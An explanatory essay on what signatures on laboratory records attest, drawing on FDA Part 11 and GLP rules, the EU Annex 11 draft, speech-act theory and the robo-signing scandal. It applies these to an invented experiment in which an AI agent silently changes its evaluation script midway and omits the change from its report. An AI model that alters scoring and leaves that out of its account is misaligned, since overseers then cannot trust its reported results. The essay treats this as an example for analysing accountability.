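# What a signature attests: authorship, review, approval and witnessing in laboratory records

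## Laboratory records, signatures and an experiment run by an AI agent

A laboratory record is a document or file that captures what people did and observed in an experiment. It may be a notebook page, a printout from a balance, a spreadsheet or the log of a computer program. Scientists keep these records because anyone who later wants to know what happened has little else to go on. In many laboratories, the people involved also sign them. A signature records a named person's claim, made on a certain date, that they did the work, checked it, approved it, take responsibility for it, or have merely read about it.

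A signature alone does not show whether the signer wrote, reviewed, approved or witnessed the record. Suppose a technician weighs a sample and writes down 2.41 grams, her supervisor looks over the page that evening, and both sign at the bottom. The technician can vouch for the number on the display, but the supervisor, who never saw the display, can vouch only that the page looks complete and the figure plausible. Someone who reads the notebook three years later may well conclude from the two signatures that both people saw the display.

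### Who relies on a signed record

The later reader is often a colleague who wants to repeat the experiment or build on it. She needs to know whom to ask about an odd figure and whether anyone besides the experimenter has looked at it.

Government inspectors read laboratory records because they did not see the work being done. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges products largely on data that companies and their contractors produce. Its good laboratory practice (GLP) rule, which dates from 1978, covers safety studies in animals and other non-human test systems and appears in the Code of Federal Regulations at 21 CFR Part 58. Under the FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2023), a testing laboratory must admit inspectors at reasonable times and let them copy study records. If it refuses, the FDA will not consider the study in support of an application.

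Signatures also set the start and end dates of a GLP study. The study begins on the day the study director, who has overall responsibility for its technical conduct, signs the protocol, and ends on the day the director signs the final report. An exact typed transcript of a tape may replace the tape if someone has dated the transcript and verified it by signature.

GLP also defines the original record, which it calls "raw data". The term covers worksheets, records, memoranda and notes, or exact copies of them, that result from the original observations and activities of a study and are needed to reconstruct and evaluate the report. A 2016 column in Spectroscopy traced the regulated use of the term to this rule and criticized some regulators for failing to define it. Reconstruction matters in practice because a report is a summary. Another person could use the original record, which is the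 first capture of the data, to rebuild that summary or discover that the data do not support it.

Good manufacturing practice, or GMP (21 CFR Parts 210 and 211), is the FDA's set of rules for making drugs, from incoming ingredients to the release of a finished batch. Part 11 (21 CFR Part 11), which the FDA issued in 1997, governs the electronic form of records and signatures that other FDA rules require. *Signature manifestations*, a section of Part 11, requires a signed electronic record to show the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship" (eCFR).

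Courts use laboratory records for other reasons, for instance to settle disputes over who invented something and when. Inventors have long kept bound notebooks for this purpose, with pages sewn in and numbered so that nobody can add or remove one unnoticed. By custom, a colleague who did not do the work signs each page to confirm having read and understood it.

### What an agent does in a machine learning experiment

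All these customs developed around people working at laboratory benches. Machine learning experiments run on computers and study models. A model is a program that gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. A common experiment is to change one thing about the training and test whether the resulting model makes fewer mistakes on questions that were not among its training examples. The error is the share of wrong answers. An evaluation script puts the questions to the model, compares its answers with the correct ones and computes the error. A run is one execution of a training or evaluation program, with its settings, logs and output.

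An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps by itself. It is typically a language model with access to tools, so its output can create a file or start a program, and the result comes back as new input. After a researcher types in a goal, the agent writes the code, starts a run, reads the log, decides what to try next, starts another run, and finally writes up the results. An agent-run experiment is one in which an agent does most of the design, coding, execution and analysis after a person has set the task.

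*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a test that the company repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

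The other example was a research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. Claude-powered agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another, recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, with about $18,000 of computing. Anthropic acknowledged that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Before the agents started, people had fixed the correctness checks in the speed test and the problem and scoring rubric in the research project. The invented experiment below contains a harder case, in which the agent can also edit the criteria used to judge its work.

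At Anthropic, the work of writing code has also shifted from people to AI. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Another instance of Claude checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

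### How much of the research agents now lead

In September 2026, Anthropic rated AI's involvement in its own AI research and development in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It used a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work stood at AL3 or higher. None of it had reached AL5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explained as finding a problem, working out what to do, building and testing a solution, and deploying it with no person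 involved.

According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records of July 2026, including Slack messages, and arranged them into 542 groups at several levels of detail. Its own model, Claude, then researched how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work and the lack of any standard method, as BusinessToday noted in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If the ratings overstated Claude's role, the 26% figure would be too high. The rise since February may be more reliable, provided that the same bias affected both dates. The index covers engineering as well as research, so 26% is not the share of experiments that agents run.

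METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August 12 and October 29, 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. METR also found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants and that progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions, as Diario Popular reported in *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. This fits the September index, in which about three quarters of the measured work lay below AL4, a level at which a person still supervises.

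Outsiders cannot check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them, saying the details could help other developers speed up.

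Figures on human attention matter at least as much to anyone who must sign for an agent's work. BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents worked more hours than its employees for the first time in March 2026, and that by August the agents employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. The same agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to reply.

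Automated monitoring does some of the checking. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and a monitor checked every action before it was executed. Raj reported that another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, went to a human. But the company built these monitors to catch dangerous behaviour. Averaging the wrong column of a table isn't dangerous, so whoever set the task has to notice that kind of error.

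### The test case

The following experiment and its numbers are invented. The experiment will serve as the test case from here on.

A researcher wants to know whether a new data filter, which discards poor examples before training, lowers a model's error. She asks an AI agent to find out. In 20 hours the agent writes 4,000 lines of code, makes 48 runs and delivers a five-page report. According to the report, error fell from 14.0% to 12.9% with the filter, or about 8% fewer mistakes.

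Midway through the work, the agent changed the evaluation script, so 10 of the 48 runs were scored differently from the rest. The change is in the logs but not in the report.

A change of this sort can greatly affect the measured error even when the model has not improved. If a model leaves some test questions blank, a script that leaves the blanks out of the total will give a lower error than one that counts them as wrong. In the test case, nobody has scored all 48 runs with a single script, so nobody knows whether the 1.1-point drop would remain. The agent may have had a sound reason for the edit, such as a bug in the old script, and the case does not depend on any intent to deceive.

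The researcher spends 90 minutes reviewing the result. She reads the five-page report and the logs of five runs, but none of the code and none of the logs from the other 43 runs. This is not necessarily negligent, since she delegated the task to save time, and 90 minutes allows a fairly careful reading of the report. But she knows the original records (the code, settings and logs) hardly at all compared with the summary, which she knows well.

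Neither GLP nor GMP applies to her experiment. A test system under GLP is an animal, a plant, a microorganism or a part of one, and she is not making a drug. The FDA's rules and the notebook custom are still useful to her because people have spent decades working out what a signature under somebody's results can mean.

Suppose, then, that her laboratory files the agent's report and wants her name under it. It could ask her to sign any of five sentences. Four of them correspond to the example meanings in Part 11, and "I read and understood this" comes from the notebook witness:

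- "I performed this."
- "I reviewed this."
- "I approve this."
- "I am responsible for this."
- "I read and understood this."

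## What US drug rules require a signature to state

FDA rules other than Part 11, known as predicate rules, determine which records need a signature. GMP, for example, requires the person who performs a laboratory test to sign or initial the record. Once an electronic record carries a signature, Part 11 governs what the signature must show, who may use it and how it stays attached to the record.

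According to the FDA's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), drug companies met with the agency in 1991 to find out how they could keep GMP records without paper. The FDA proposed a rule in 1994 and issued the final version in March 1997. In a long preamble, the agency answers public comments one by one, gives its reasons, and expands on several points that the regulation covers only briefly.

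### Name, time, meaning and display

Besides the meaning of the signature, section 11.50 requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name and the date and time of signing. All three must appear in every human-readable form of the record. The wording has not changed since 1997, and the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations, still showed it in June 2026.

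A signature on paper usually sits beside a typed name. Someone who signs electronically may enter only a user code and a password, neither of which has to resemble a name. One commenter assumed that a system could display the user code instead of the signer's name. The FDA disagreed because a code is not a name. It also wanted the printed name to impress on signers that signing is important.

Several commenters objected that recording the time as well as the date would be costly or unnecessary. The agency replied that the time of a signature can be critical in showing whether someone falsified a record. Without it, it may be nearly impossible to tell whether an approval came before or after a revision made the same day. The time shown is the signer's local time. In the test case, it would show that the researcher signed after the agent had changed the evaluation script, but not whether she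 knew about the change.

The rule introduces its four meanings with "such as", so they are only examples. Readers of paper records usually learned a signature's meaning from the context or from printed phrases such as "performed by" and "reviewed by". The FDA wanted electronic records to carry the same information. One commenter feared that this would lead to long explanations of each signature and of the signer's credentials. The agency answered in comment 105 that the statement need only show what the act of signing means.

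A single word is therefore enough. This makes the rule easy to follow, but it limits what a reader learns from the signature. "Review" satisfies section 11.50 whether the reviewer read every log or only a summary. The researcher, who read the logs of five runs, could sign with the same word as a colleague who had read all 48.

One signature can also cover several pieces of work. A commenter asked about a laboratory employee who enters a group of test results under one signing. The FDA replied that GMP permits this, as long as the record clearly shows that the signer performed all the tests. By the same reasoning, one signature could cover all 48 runs if the record made that clear.

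The display requirement changed during the rulemaking. The 1994 proposal required the record itself to contain the name, time and meaning. Commenters pointed out that a database could store codes and produce the full text whenever someone opened the record, and the agency agreed. A system may keep the information in the record or in an associated one, provided that it appears on every screen display and printout. A laboratory that exported a signed report without the line "Reviewed by" would break the rule. The name, time and meaning are also subject to the same controls as the record itself, so nobody may secretly change "review" to "approval" later.

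Another commenter asked whether a public key certificate could state a signature's meaning. A digital signature, in the technical sense, is a value that software computes from a record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and a certificate is a file that links the public key to a named person. The FDA explained in comment 106 that it did not expect the certificate to state the meaning, because the key generally stays the same while the meaning depends on the record. The same person may sign one record as its author and the next as a reviewer. People may hold a separate key for each meaning, but the display of the record must still make the meaning clear.

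Meeting these requirements does not make the record correct. When a commenter objected that section 11.50 would not protect against inaccurate entries, the FDA replied in comment 99 that this was not its purpose. The section exists to document who signed, when, and what the signature meant, so that a reader can see who was responsible for what. Even if the 12.9% error figure in the agent's report is wrong, a signature with a name, a time and the word "review" still complies fully.

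### Authentication and attestation

A signature serves for both authentication and attestation. Authentication establishes who signed which record and whether anyone has altered the record since. Attestation is the claim the signer makes by signing, for example that she reviewed the report. Most of the signature controls in Part 11 concern authentication, although the FDA did not divide its rule in these terms. Attestation appears mainly in the short statement of the signature's meaning.

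Section 11.70, an authentication rule, requires a link between a signature and its record, so that nobody can cut out or copy the signature to falsify a record "by ordinary means". The 1994 proposal was stricter and required signatures to be "verifiably bound" to their records. After many objections, the FDA chose "linked" to leave companies free to use any suitable technology. It added "by ordinary means" because a determined forger may defeat almost any safeguard. But it refused to rely on office procedures alone, because people can get around them more easily and they may differ between the sender and the recipient of a record. A digital signature is one way to make the link, because if someone copies it onto a second record, the check on that record fails.

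The rule also aims to stop signers from easily disowning what they signed. The FDA listed three denials that a signer should not readily be able to make: that she did not sign the record, that it is not the record she signed, or that someone altered it afterwards. All three concern authentication, so ruling them out does not show that what she signed is true.

If the researcher signs the agent's five-page report as "reviewed", software can confirm that her key signed exactly those five pages and that nobody has changed them, but not that she read them. The signature also covers only the file she signed. If the agent later overwrote the log of run 17, the signature on the report would still pass the check. A provenance record, a machine-made record of the code, data and settings behind a result, can help detect such a change. This is still authentication, though, and no check of a file can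 show whether the researcher understood the change to the evaluation script.

### Why each signature belongs to one person

Section 11.100 of the FDA rule requires each electronic signature to be unique to one individual and forbids anyone else to reuse it, so that the signature can be traced to a particular person. An organization must verify a person's identity before it issues or approves their signature. Unless the signature relies on biometrics such as a fingerprint, it must have at least two components, typically a user code and a password, and only its genuine owner may use it.

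Section 11.10(j) requires companies to have written policies that hold individuals "accountable and responsible" for actions under their electronic signatures. The FDA was concerned that employees might take a password less seriously than a pen. It first proposed "liable", but accepted "responsible" as more positive and better suited to a broad range of disciplinary measures. Some commenters wanted an exception for people whose signatures had been compromised. The agency agreed that discipline should have reasonable limits where the employee was not at fault, but wrote no exception into the rule because doing so might encourage people to fabricate "mistakes".

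The FDA allows one person to sign on behalf of another. The signer must use their own name and note whom they are signing for. If Mr. Lee signs for Dr. Ortiz, the record must show Lee's signature followed by "for Dr. Ortiz". It must not show Ortiz's signature, even if she gave permission.

The same principle applies to supervisors, who may overrule a member of staff but must leave both signatures in the record. Some commenters wanted to let supervisors replace a subordinate's signature with their own, but the FDA called this falsification. A reader of such a record could not tell that the subordinate had signed, or that they may have reached a different conclusion.

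### Whether an AI agent can sign

Part 11 defines an electronic signature as one or more computer symbols that an individual has "executed, adopted, or authorized" to bind them in law just as their handwritten signature would. It does not define "individual", but the FDA addressed the term in the preamble. When a commenter asked it to accept signatures that belong to organizations (comment 116), the FDA answered that electronic signatures are "those of individual human beings and not organizations". It did not regard a corporate seal as an individual's signature. It replaced "person" with "individual" in the definition to make this clear, because the underlying statute counts companies as persons.

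Another commenter asked whether "persons" included devices, since computers often put time stamps on records without direct human involvement. The FDA said no, and that applying a time stamp is not applying a signature. It also declined to add "or devices" to the definition of a closed system, because the rule was primarily about communication among humans.

Under the FDA's 1997 explanation of the word "individual", an AI agent is a device, not a human being, so it cannot hold a signature under Part 11. The regulation itself does not expressly ban signatures by software. The preamble's sample letter, in which a company declares its electronic signatures legally binding, covers signatures by "employees, agents, or representatives", but "agents" here means people who act for the company, not software.

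#### An agent with its own account

If the laboratory gives the agent its own account, called "agent-07", the log can show that agent-07, not the researcher, changed the evaluation script. But the entry only records an event. If the software also let agent-07 click a button marked "Reviewed", the resulting line would look like a signature without being one under Part 11, and a later reader might easily mistake it for a second person's review.

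Part 11 may not require the log entry. The FDA rule calls for a secure, computer-generated history, called an audit trail, of the "operator entries and actions" that create, modify or delete electronic records. The 1994 proposal would have covered every operation that wrote to a file. Commenters objected that this would include temporary files and internal buffers, and the FDA narrowed the requirement. It said that its primary concern at the time was the integrity of human actions, and that it would propose changes if experience showed a need for audit trails of device operations.

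The April 2024 edition of the FDA rule still refers to operators. On a narrow reading, an agent's edit to a scoring script is a device operation and falls outside the requirement, although it may affect the reported result far more than a temporary file would. On a broader reading, the person who started the agent is the operator, and the edit counts as her action. The rule also prohibits changes to a record that obscure earlier information, and it does not limit this to changes by people. A company that let agents alter regulated records would be wise to log every alteration under either reading, since an audit trail is meant to show who did what and when.

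#### An agent using a person's credentials

Letting the agent use the researcher's own login may be more convenient, because it already gives access to her files, but the log will then record the agent's change to the evaluation script as hers. Anyone who reads the log later will reasonably conclude that she altered the scoring halfway through her own experiment, when she did not know about the change.

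If the agent also signs with the researcher's code and password, it breaks the rule that only the genuine owner may use a signature, even if she gave permission. Some commenters wanted the text to refer to "unauthorized" use of another person's signature. The FDA refused because this could imply that such use was acceptable with authorization. The word "authorized" in the definition of an electronic signature therefore does not let the researcher lend hers to the agent.

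When someone signs several times in one session, Part 11 requires all components of the signature the first time and only one of them after that. The FDA worried that the signer might leave the workstation and that somebody else would then sign in her name. Its preamble describes three safeguards: the signer stays close to the workstation, the system logs her out after a short period without activity, and only she knows and can use the remaining component.

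An agent that works for 20 hours under her login undermines the first two, because she is away from the workstation for most of that time and the agent's activity may keep the session from timing out. Her signature then depends only on the remaining component. If that is a password saved in a file the agent can read, nothing technical prevents the agent from signing as her.

#### Signing for an agent

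The "X for Y" form does not solve the problem either. "Agent-07 for the researcher" would require the agent to apply its own signature, and it has none. With "the researcher for agent-07", she would be signing for an agent that had no authority to sign.

The researcher can therefore sign only for her own claims. The record's ordinary text may still name the agent, for instance in a line stating that agent-07 wrote the code and made the 48 runs. If she signs below that line as a reviewer, she is claiming that she reviewed the record, and the agent makes no claim.

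### Which records Part 11 covers

Part 11 covers electronic records that FDA regulations require and those that companies submit to the agency under the two main statutes it administers. Ordinary machine learning research produces neither kind. The 2024 edition of the rule contains eleven paragraphs of exceptions for particular records or signatures. The rule also does not cover computers that only help to produce paper records. The FDA compared a computer in that role to a typewriter or a pen.

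Section 11.50 applies to every signed electronic record within its scope, even if nobody was required to sign it. The FDA reasoned that if a record is important enough to sign, a reader should be able to see who signed it, when and why.

The invented experiment would come under Part 11 if it were part of regulated work. For instance, a laboratory might use the model to score tissue images in a GLP safety study and keep the scores electronically as part of the required study records. As it stands, no FDA inspector will ask the researcher what her signature means. Her laboratory can still follow the rule voluntarily, and recording the signer's name, the time of signing and the meaning of the signature would take little effort.

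### The European draft on signature meaning

The European Union's counterpart to Part 11 is Annex 11 of its GMP guidelines, which covers computerised systems. A group of EU inspectors is revising it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body of medicines inspectorates. The July 2025 draft, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, resembles the US rule in many respects but focuses more on the moment of signing.

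Part 11 requires a record to display the meaning of a signature but does not specify how that meaning is supplied. A system could automatically attach "review" to everything a certain employee signs. Under the PIC/S draft, the system should make it clear to users when they are signing and, where applicable, prompt them for the meaning, "e.g. reviewer or approver". Users would also have to authenticate themselves again in full when they sign. For further signatures immediately after the first, a password or biometric check would be enough, but the system could never rely on the earlier login alone. This would make it harder for an agent to sign records in a session that a person had left open.

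A prompt makes the signer choose among the possible claims but does not require her to state how much she examined. The researcher could select "reviewer" after spending 90 minutes or five minutes with the agent's work. People who sign many records a day may well pick the usual option without thinking.

Under the draft, a displayed signature would contain somewhat more than in the United States: the full name, the username, the date and time, the time zone where needed, and "where applicable" the signer's role (a position, such as laboratory manager) and the meaning (an act, such as approval). "Where applicable" seems to cover both role and meaning, which would make the draft less strict about meaning than section 11.50. The draft's signature requirements also apply only where GMP demands a signature.

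The draft is more explicit about later changes. A system should either prevent changes to a signed record or make a changed record clearly appear as unsigned. For a paper signature on an electronic record, PIC/S suggests printing a hash code on the signature page. This is a short value computed from the file, and a changed file will almost certainly give a different one.

The draft has the same weakness as Part 11 when software does the work. It requires a unique personal account for every user and treats shared accounts, except those with read-only access, as a violation of data integrity. But its audit trail covers "all manual user interactions", and an agent's edit to a script is hardly manual. The system should also prompt users for a reason when they change data. The FDA left this requirement out of Part 11 because other regulations already contained it where necessary. A stated reason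 for the new scoring would have helped the researcher, who could not tell from the report that anything had changed.

The draft had apparently not become final by the end of 2026. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2025), the public consultation ran from July 10 to October 7, 2025, and the drafting group was still working on the final text afterwards. The same was true of Annex 22, a new annex on artificial intelligence in drug manufacture that the group had split off from the revision. *Annex 11 Draft* described the plan at the time of the consultation, which was to publish final versions from 2026.

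GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead* reported that by June 2026 the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 but still had to review them in detail. That review was expected to end over the summer. The GMP news page *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?* lists related news up to December 2, 2026, and does not mention an adopted Annex 11. Because the list is short, the omission is only weak evidence that the text was still a draft.

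## When a signature is honest

Part 11 lets a signer state the meaning of a signature in one word, but it provides no test of whether she is entitled to use that word. The requirements for an honest signature depend on the word, because "I reviewed this" is a claim that can be true or false, while "I approve this" changes what other people may do.

### Asserting, authorising and undertaking

The philosopher J. L. Austin argued that people often use speech to do things as well as to describe the world. A registrar marries a couple by pronouncing them married, and a person makes a promise by saying "I promise." In *How To Do Things with Words*, Austin distinguished five classes of such speech acts, including exercitives, in which speakers use a power they hold, and commissives, in which they commit themselves to something.

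John Searle reworked the scheme in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), partly by asking whether the words must match the world or the world must match the words. If a list of the chemicals on a shelf is wrong, someone should correct the list, but if the shelf doesn't match an order for chemicals, someone should restock it. A third kind of speech act, which Searle called a declaration, changes a state of affairs by being made, as when an employer says "You're fired".

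Neither philosopher was writing about laboratory signatures, but their distinctions sort the five sentences that the researcher might sign into three kinds of act:

- **Asserting a fact:** "I performed this", "I reviewed this" and "I read and understood this" have to match what happened.
- **Authorising something:** "I approve this" uses a power. Before the signature a batch of a drug may be on hold, and after it the company may ship the batch.
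- **Undertaking to answer for something:** "I am responsible for this" commits the signer, and her later conduct has to match her words.

An authorisation can be what Austin called a misfire, where the person lacks the standing to perform the act, or an abuse, where the act takes effect but the person is insincere. If a student signs "approved" on a drug batch, the batch is not approved, because the student has no authority to approve it. A manager with the proper authority does approve the batch by signing, even if she has looked at none of the test results. Her approval is honest only if she has the authority, intends to allow what the approval permits, and has made whatever checks people rely on an approver to make.

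A promise to answer for the work is honest if the signer intends to keep it and has good reason to think she can. She needs access to the records, enough knowledge to explain them, and the power to correct or withdraw the result. If she knows she lacks these, the promise is insincere even if she means well. "Responsible" can also describe the past, as in "I was in charge of this project", in which case the signer is making an assertion rather than a promise.

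One signature may do several of these things. Searle remarked that people often perform more than one kind of act in the same utterance. Signing something as "approved" commonly also conveys "I read it", and that implied assertion has to be honest too.

### Four questions about an assertion

Whether someone can honestly sign an assertion depends on four questions:

1. Is the sentence true?
2. Does the signer have the kind of grounds that the wording implies?
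3. Could the signer understand what she is vouching for?
4. Would a normal reader take more from the sentence than the signer believes?

A false statement can be honest, as when a technician unknowingly records the wrong weight from a faulty balance. But a signer who knows that a statement is false, or who suspects it and doesn't check, already has enough reason not to sign.

A signer's grounds are how she knows the facts: she did the thing, saw it, read about it, or heard about it from someone else. These grounds have no strict ranking, since a person who reads a complete log may learn more than one who watched the screen. But they support different words, since "witnessed" implies seeing and "performed" implies doing. If the researcher signed the sentence "All 48 runs finished without an error" after reading five logs, she would be vouching for 43 runs she knew nothing about, even if the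 sentence happened to be true.

The question about understanding matters when someone has looked at everything but understood little. A colleague who does not program could scroll through all 4,000 lines of the agent's code and truthfully sign that he had read them, but he could not honestly sign "I read and understood this".

The last question is meant for sentences that are true but misleading. The researcher read five of the 48 logs, so "I reviewed the logs" is literally true, but most readers would take it to mean all of them. A normal reader here is someone outside the laboratory who does not know its habits. The signer cannot prevent every misreading, but she is responsible for any she can easily foresee.

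### Robo-signing

The American foreclosure scandal of 2010 concerned whether signers had grounds for what they signed. In 23 US states and other jurisdictions, a lender has to go to court to take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. If nobody disputes the facts, the judge can decide the case without a trial, using an affidavit, a written statement that the signer swears is true. Thomas Cox, a volunteer lawyer for homeowners in Maine, told Congress in *Foreclosed Justice* (2010) that the signer must have personal knowledge of the facts, and that if the homeowner does not respond, the affidavit is the only evidence before the judge.

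Jeffrey Stephan led the team that prepared such papers at GMAC Mortgage, a company that collected loan payments and handled foreclosures. In the Palm Beach County Circuit Court's *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), he estimated that his team brought him 10,000 documents a month. He agreed that he did not sign them on personal knowledge. Asked how the company picked the witnesses to his signature, he said they were "just chosen randomly".

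Cox questioned Stephan under oath in June 2010. In the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Stephan said he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. These included deeds and mortgage transfers as well as affidavits. He thought he spent five to ten minutes on an affidavit for a judgment without trial, but he cannot have spent that long on every document, since 400 documents at five minutes each would take 33 hours.

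Stephan described which parts of an affidavit he checked. He compared the balance, interest, late charges and a few other figures with the company's computer system, and he checked the borrower's name and his own authority to sign for the company concerned. He did not read every paragraph or inspect the attached documents. He agreed that he did not know whether anything in the affidavits was true apart from the balances and the due date. His staff then took the affidavits to a notary, but he did not appear before the notary himself.

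His statements of personal knowledge were therefore false, regardless of what the borrowers owed. He had little basis for vouching even for the figures. Cox pointed out that Stephan compared them with a screen but did not know how anyone had calculated them or kept the system accurate. The researcher would have a similar problem if she checked the 12.9% in the agent's report against the agent's own log. A match would confirm that the agent had copied the number correctly, but not that it had scored all the runs in the same way.

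Stephan had no obvious incentive to deceive. He testified that his pay did not depend on how many documents he signed, and he believed he was following company policy. He had long experience in foreclosure work, so he could probably have understood the files if he had read them. But GMAC had arranged his job so that he signed far more than he could read.

The Maine trial court found that his affidavit had been submitted in bad faith and ordered Fannie Mae, the mortgage company that had brought the case, to pay $23,779.36 of the homeowner's legal costs. On appeal, Justice Gorman wrote for the majority in *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* (2011) that the affidavit was "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice". The majority still upheld the trial court's decision and declined to require a finding of contempt, which no American court had made under that rule.

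#### The defence that the facts were right

GMAC called the problem "a procedural error". In a statement in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, the company said it believed that the affidavits were factually accurate and that its review had found no misstatement of details such as the loan balance. If so, the only false statements in the affidavits were those about Stephan's own knowledge.

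In the Maine case, Justice Levy, who dissented because he wanted a hearing on contempt, rejected this defence. Stephan had sworn that true copies of the loan papers were attached, but an agreement changing the loan's terms was missing. According to Harvard Law School's *Maine Supreme Court denies foreclosure when the lender filed fraudulent affidavits*, the signer of another affidavit swore that a mortgage transfer had been recorded when nobody had recorded it yet.

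*A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), by the Office of Inspector General of the US housing department (HUD), gives wider evidence from reviews of the five largest servicers of government-insured mortgages. It defined robo-signing as signing documents automatically without reviewing or verifying the facts. The reviewers found robo-signing at all five companies, and unsupported or miscalculated debts at two. Some Wells Fargo employees signed hundreds of affidavits a day, and most of them checked only that their own name was typed correctly. The company had made some of them vice presidents solely so that they could sign, which makes matters worse because a reader will assume that a vice president knows more than a clerk.

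In February 2012, the five companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 state attorneys general. Besides robo-signing, the sum covered other violations listed in HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012), including deceptive practices in offering borrowers new loan terms. The settlement also required signers of future affidavits to have personal knowledge, from their own review, that the contents were accurate and complete, and to confirm that they had examined reliable evidence of the default.

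### A certification with a stated limit

The head of a large company cannot personally check every invoice behind its accounts, but Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state without qualification that they have reviewed the report. They must also state, "based on the officer's knowledge", that it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and fairly presents the company's finances.

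An officer knows first-hand whether she has read the report, but she relies mostly on other people to know whether its figures are correct. The qualifier makes this clear. Stephan's affidavits had no such qualifier. He swore to personal knowledge of the loans when all he had was a few figures on a screen.

A qualifier can also reward ignorance, since an officer who asks fewer questions knows less that could contradict the report. Section 302 addresses this by making the officers certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed those controls to bring material information to their attention, and have recently evaluated whether the controls work.

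The researcher could truthfully sign "To my knowledge, the 12.9% error is correct". But a reader would learn little from this without knowing that she had read five of the 48 logs and none of the code.

### Whether readers discount signatures anyway

Some people would say that this takes signatures too literally. Anyone who has worked in an office knows that a manager who signs 400 documents a day has not read them. On this view, "reviewed" has come to mean only that the manager received the document, readers discount it accordingly, and the signature is a harmless formality. Similarly, website owners know that hardly anyone who clicks "I have read and agree to the terms" has read them.

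But the click can still bind the customer, because agreeing is an undertaking, and people can agree to things they have not read. Only the assertion "I have read" has become a formality. An approval or a promise can also still take effect when everyone knows that the signer barely looked. The objection therefore applies mainly to assertions, and to those only if the reader knows about the habit.

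The Maine judge evidently did not. He had ruled the homeowner liable, relying partly on Stephan's affidavit, and he withdrew that ruling after the deposition. Few other people could question such papers. Cox estimated that fewer than 6% of the Maine homeowners who needed legal help could get it. Levy added that a judge can question a live witness, whereas a careless affidavit may look as trustworthy as a careful one.

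Close colleagues may know that a certain supervisor signs everything, but an inspector or a scientist who repeats the work three years later probably won't. Discounting signatures is also unfair to careful reviewers, because readers who cannot tell a full review from a glance will trust both signatures equally little. If every reader completely discounted a signature's stated meaning, the FDA's requirement to state it would serve no purpose.

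The objection is right that usage determines what words mean. A laboratory could define "reviewed" as "read the report and the logs of at least five runs" and print that definition beside the signature. The researcher could then sign honestly. An unwritten habit does not have the same effect, because an outside reader cannot learn of it.

### Whether signing makes people more honest

Signatures that readers ignore might still be worth collecting if signing made people more truthful. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. Governments tried to apply the finding.

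*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) describes the original experiments. In the first, 101 students did a paid task and then reported their earnings and travel costs on a mock tax form. One third signed at the top, one third at the bottom and one third not at all. In a declaration structured much like a Sarbanes-Oxley certification, the signers stated that they had carefully examined the form and that it was correct and complete "to the best of my knowledge and belief". The experimenters, who secretly knew the true scores, found that students who signed at the top exaggerated less. A second experiment with 60 students gave a similar result. In a third experiment, car insurance customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom.

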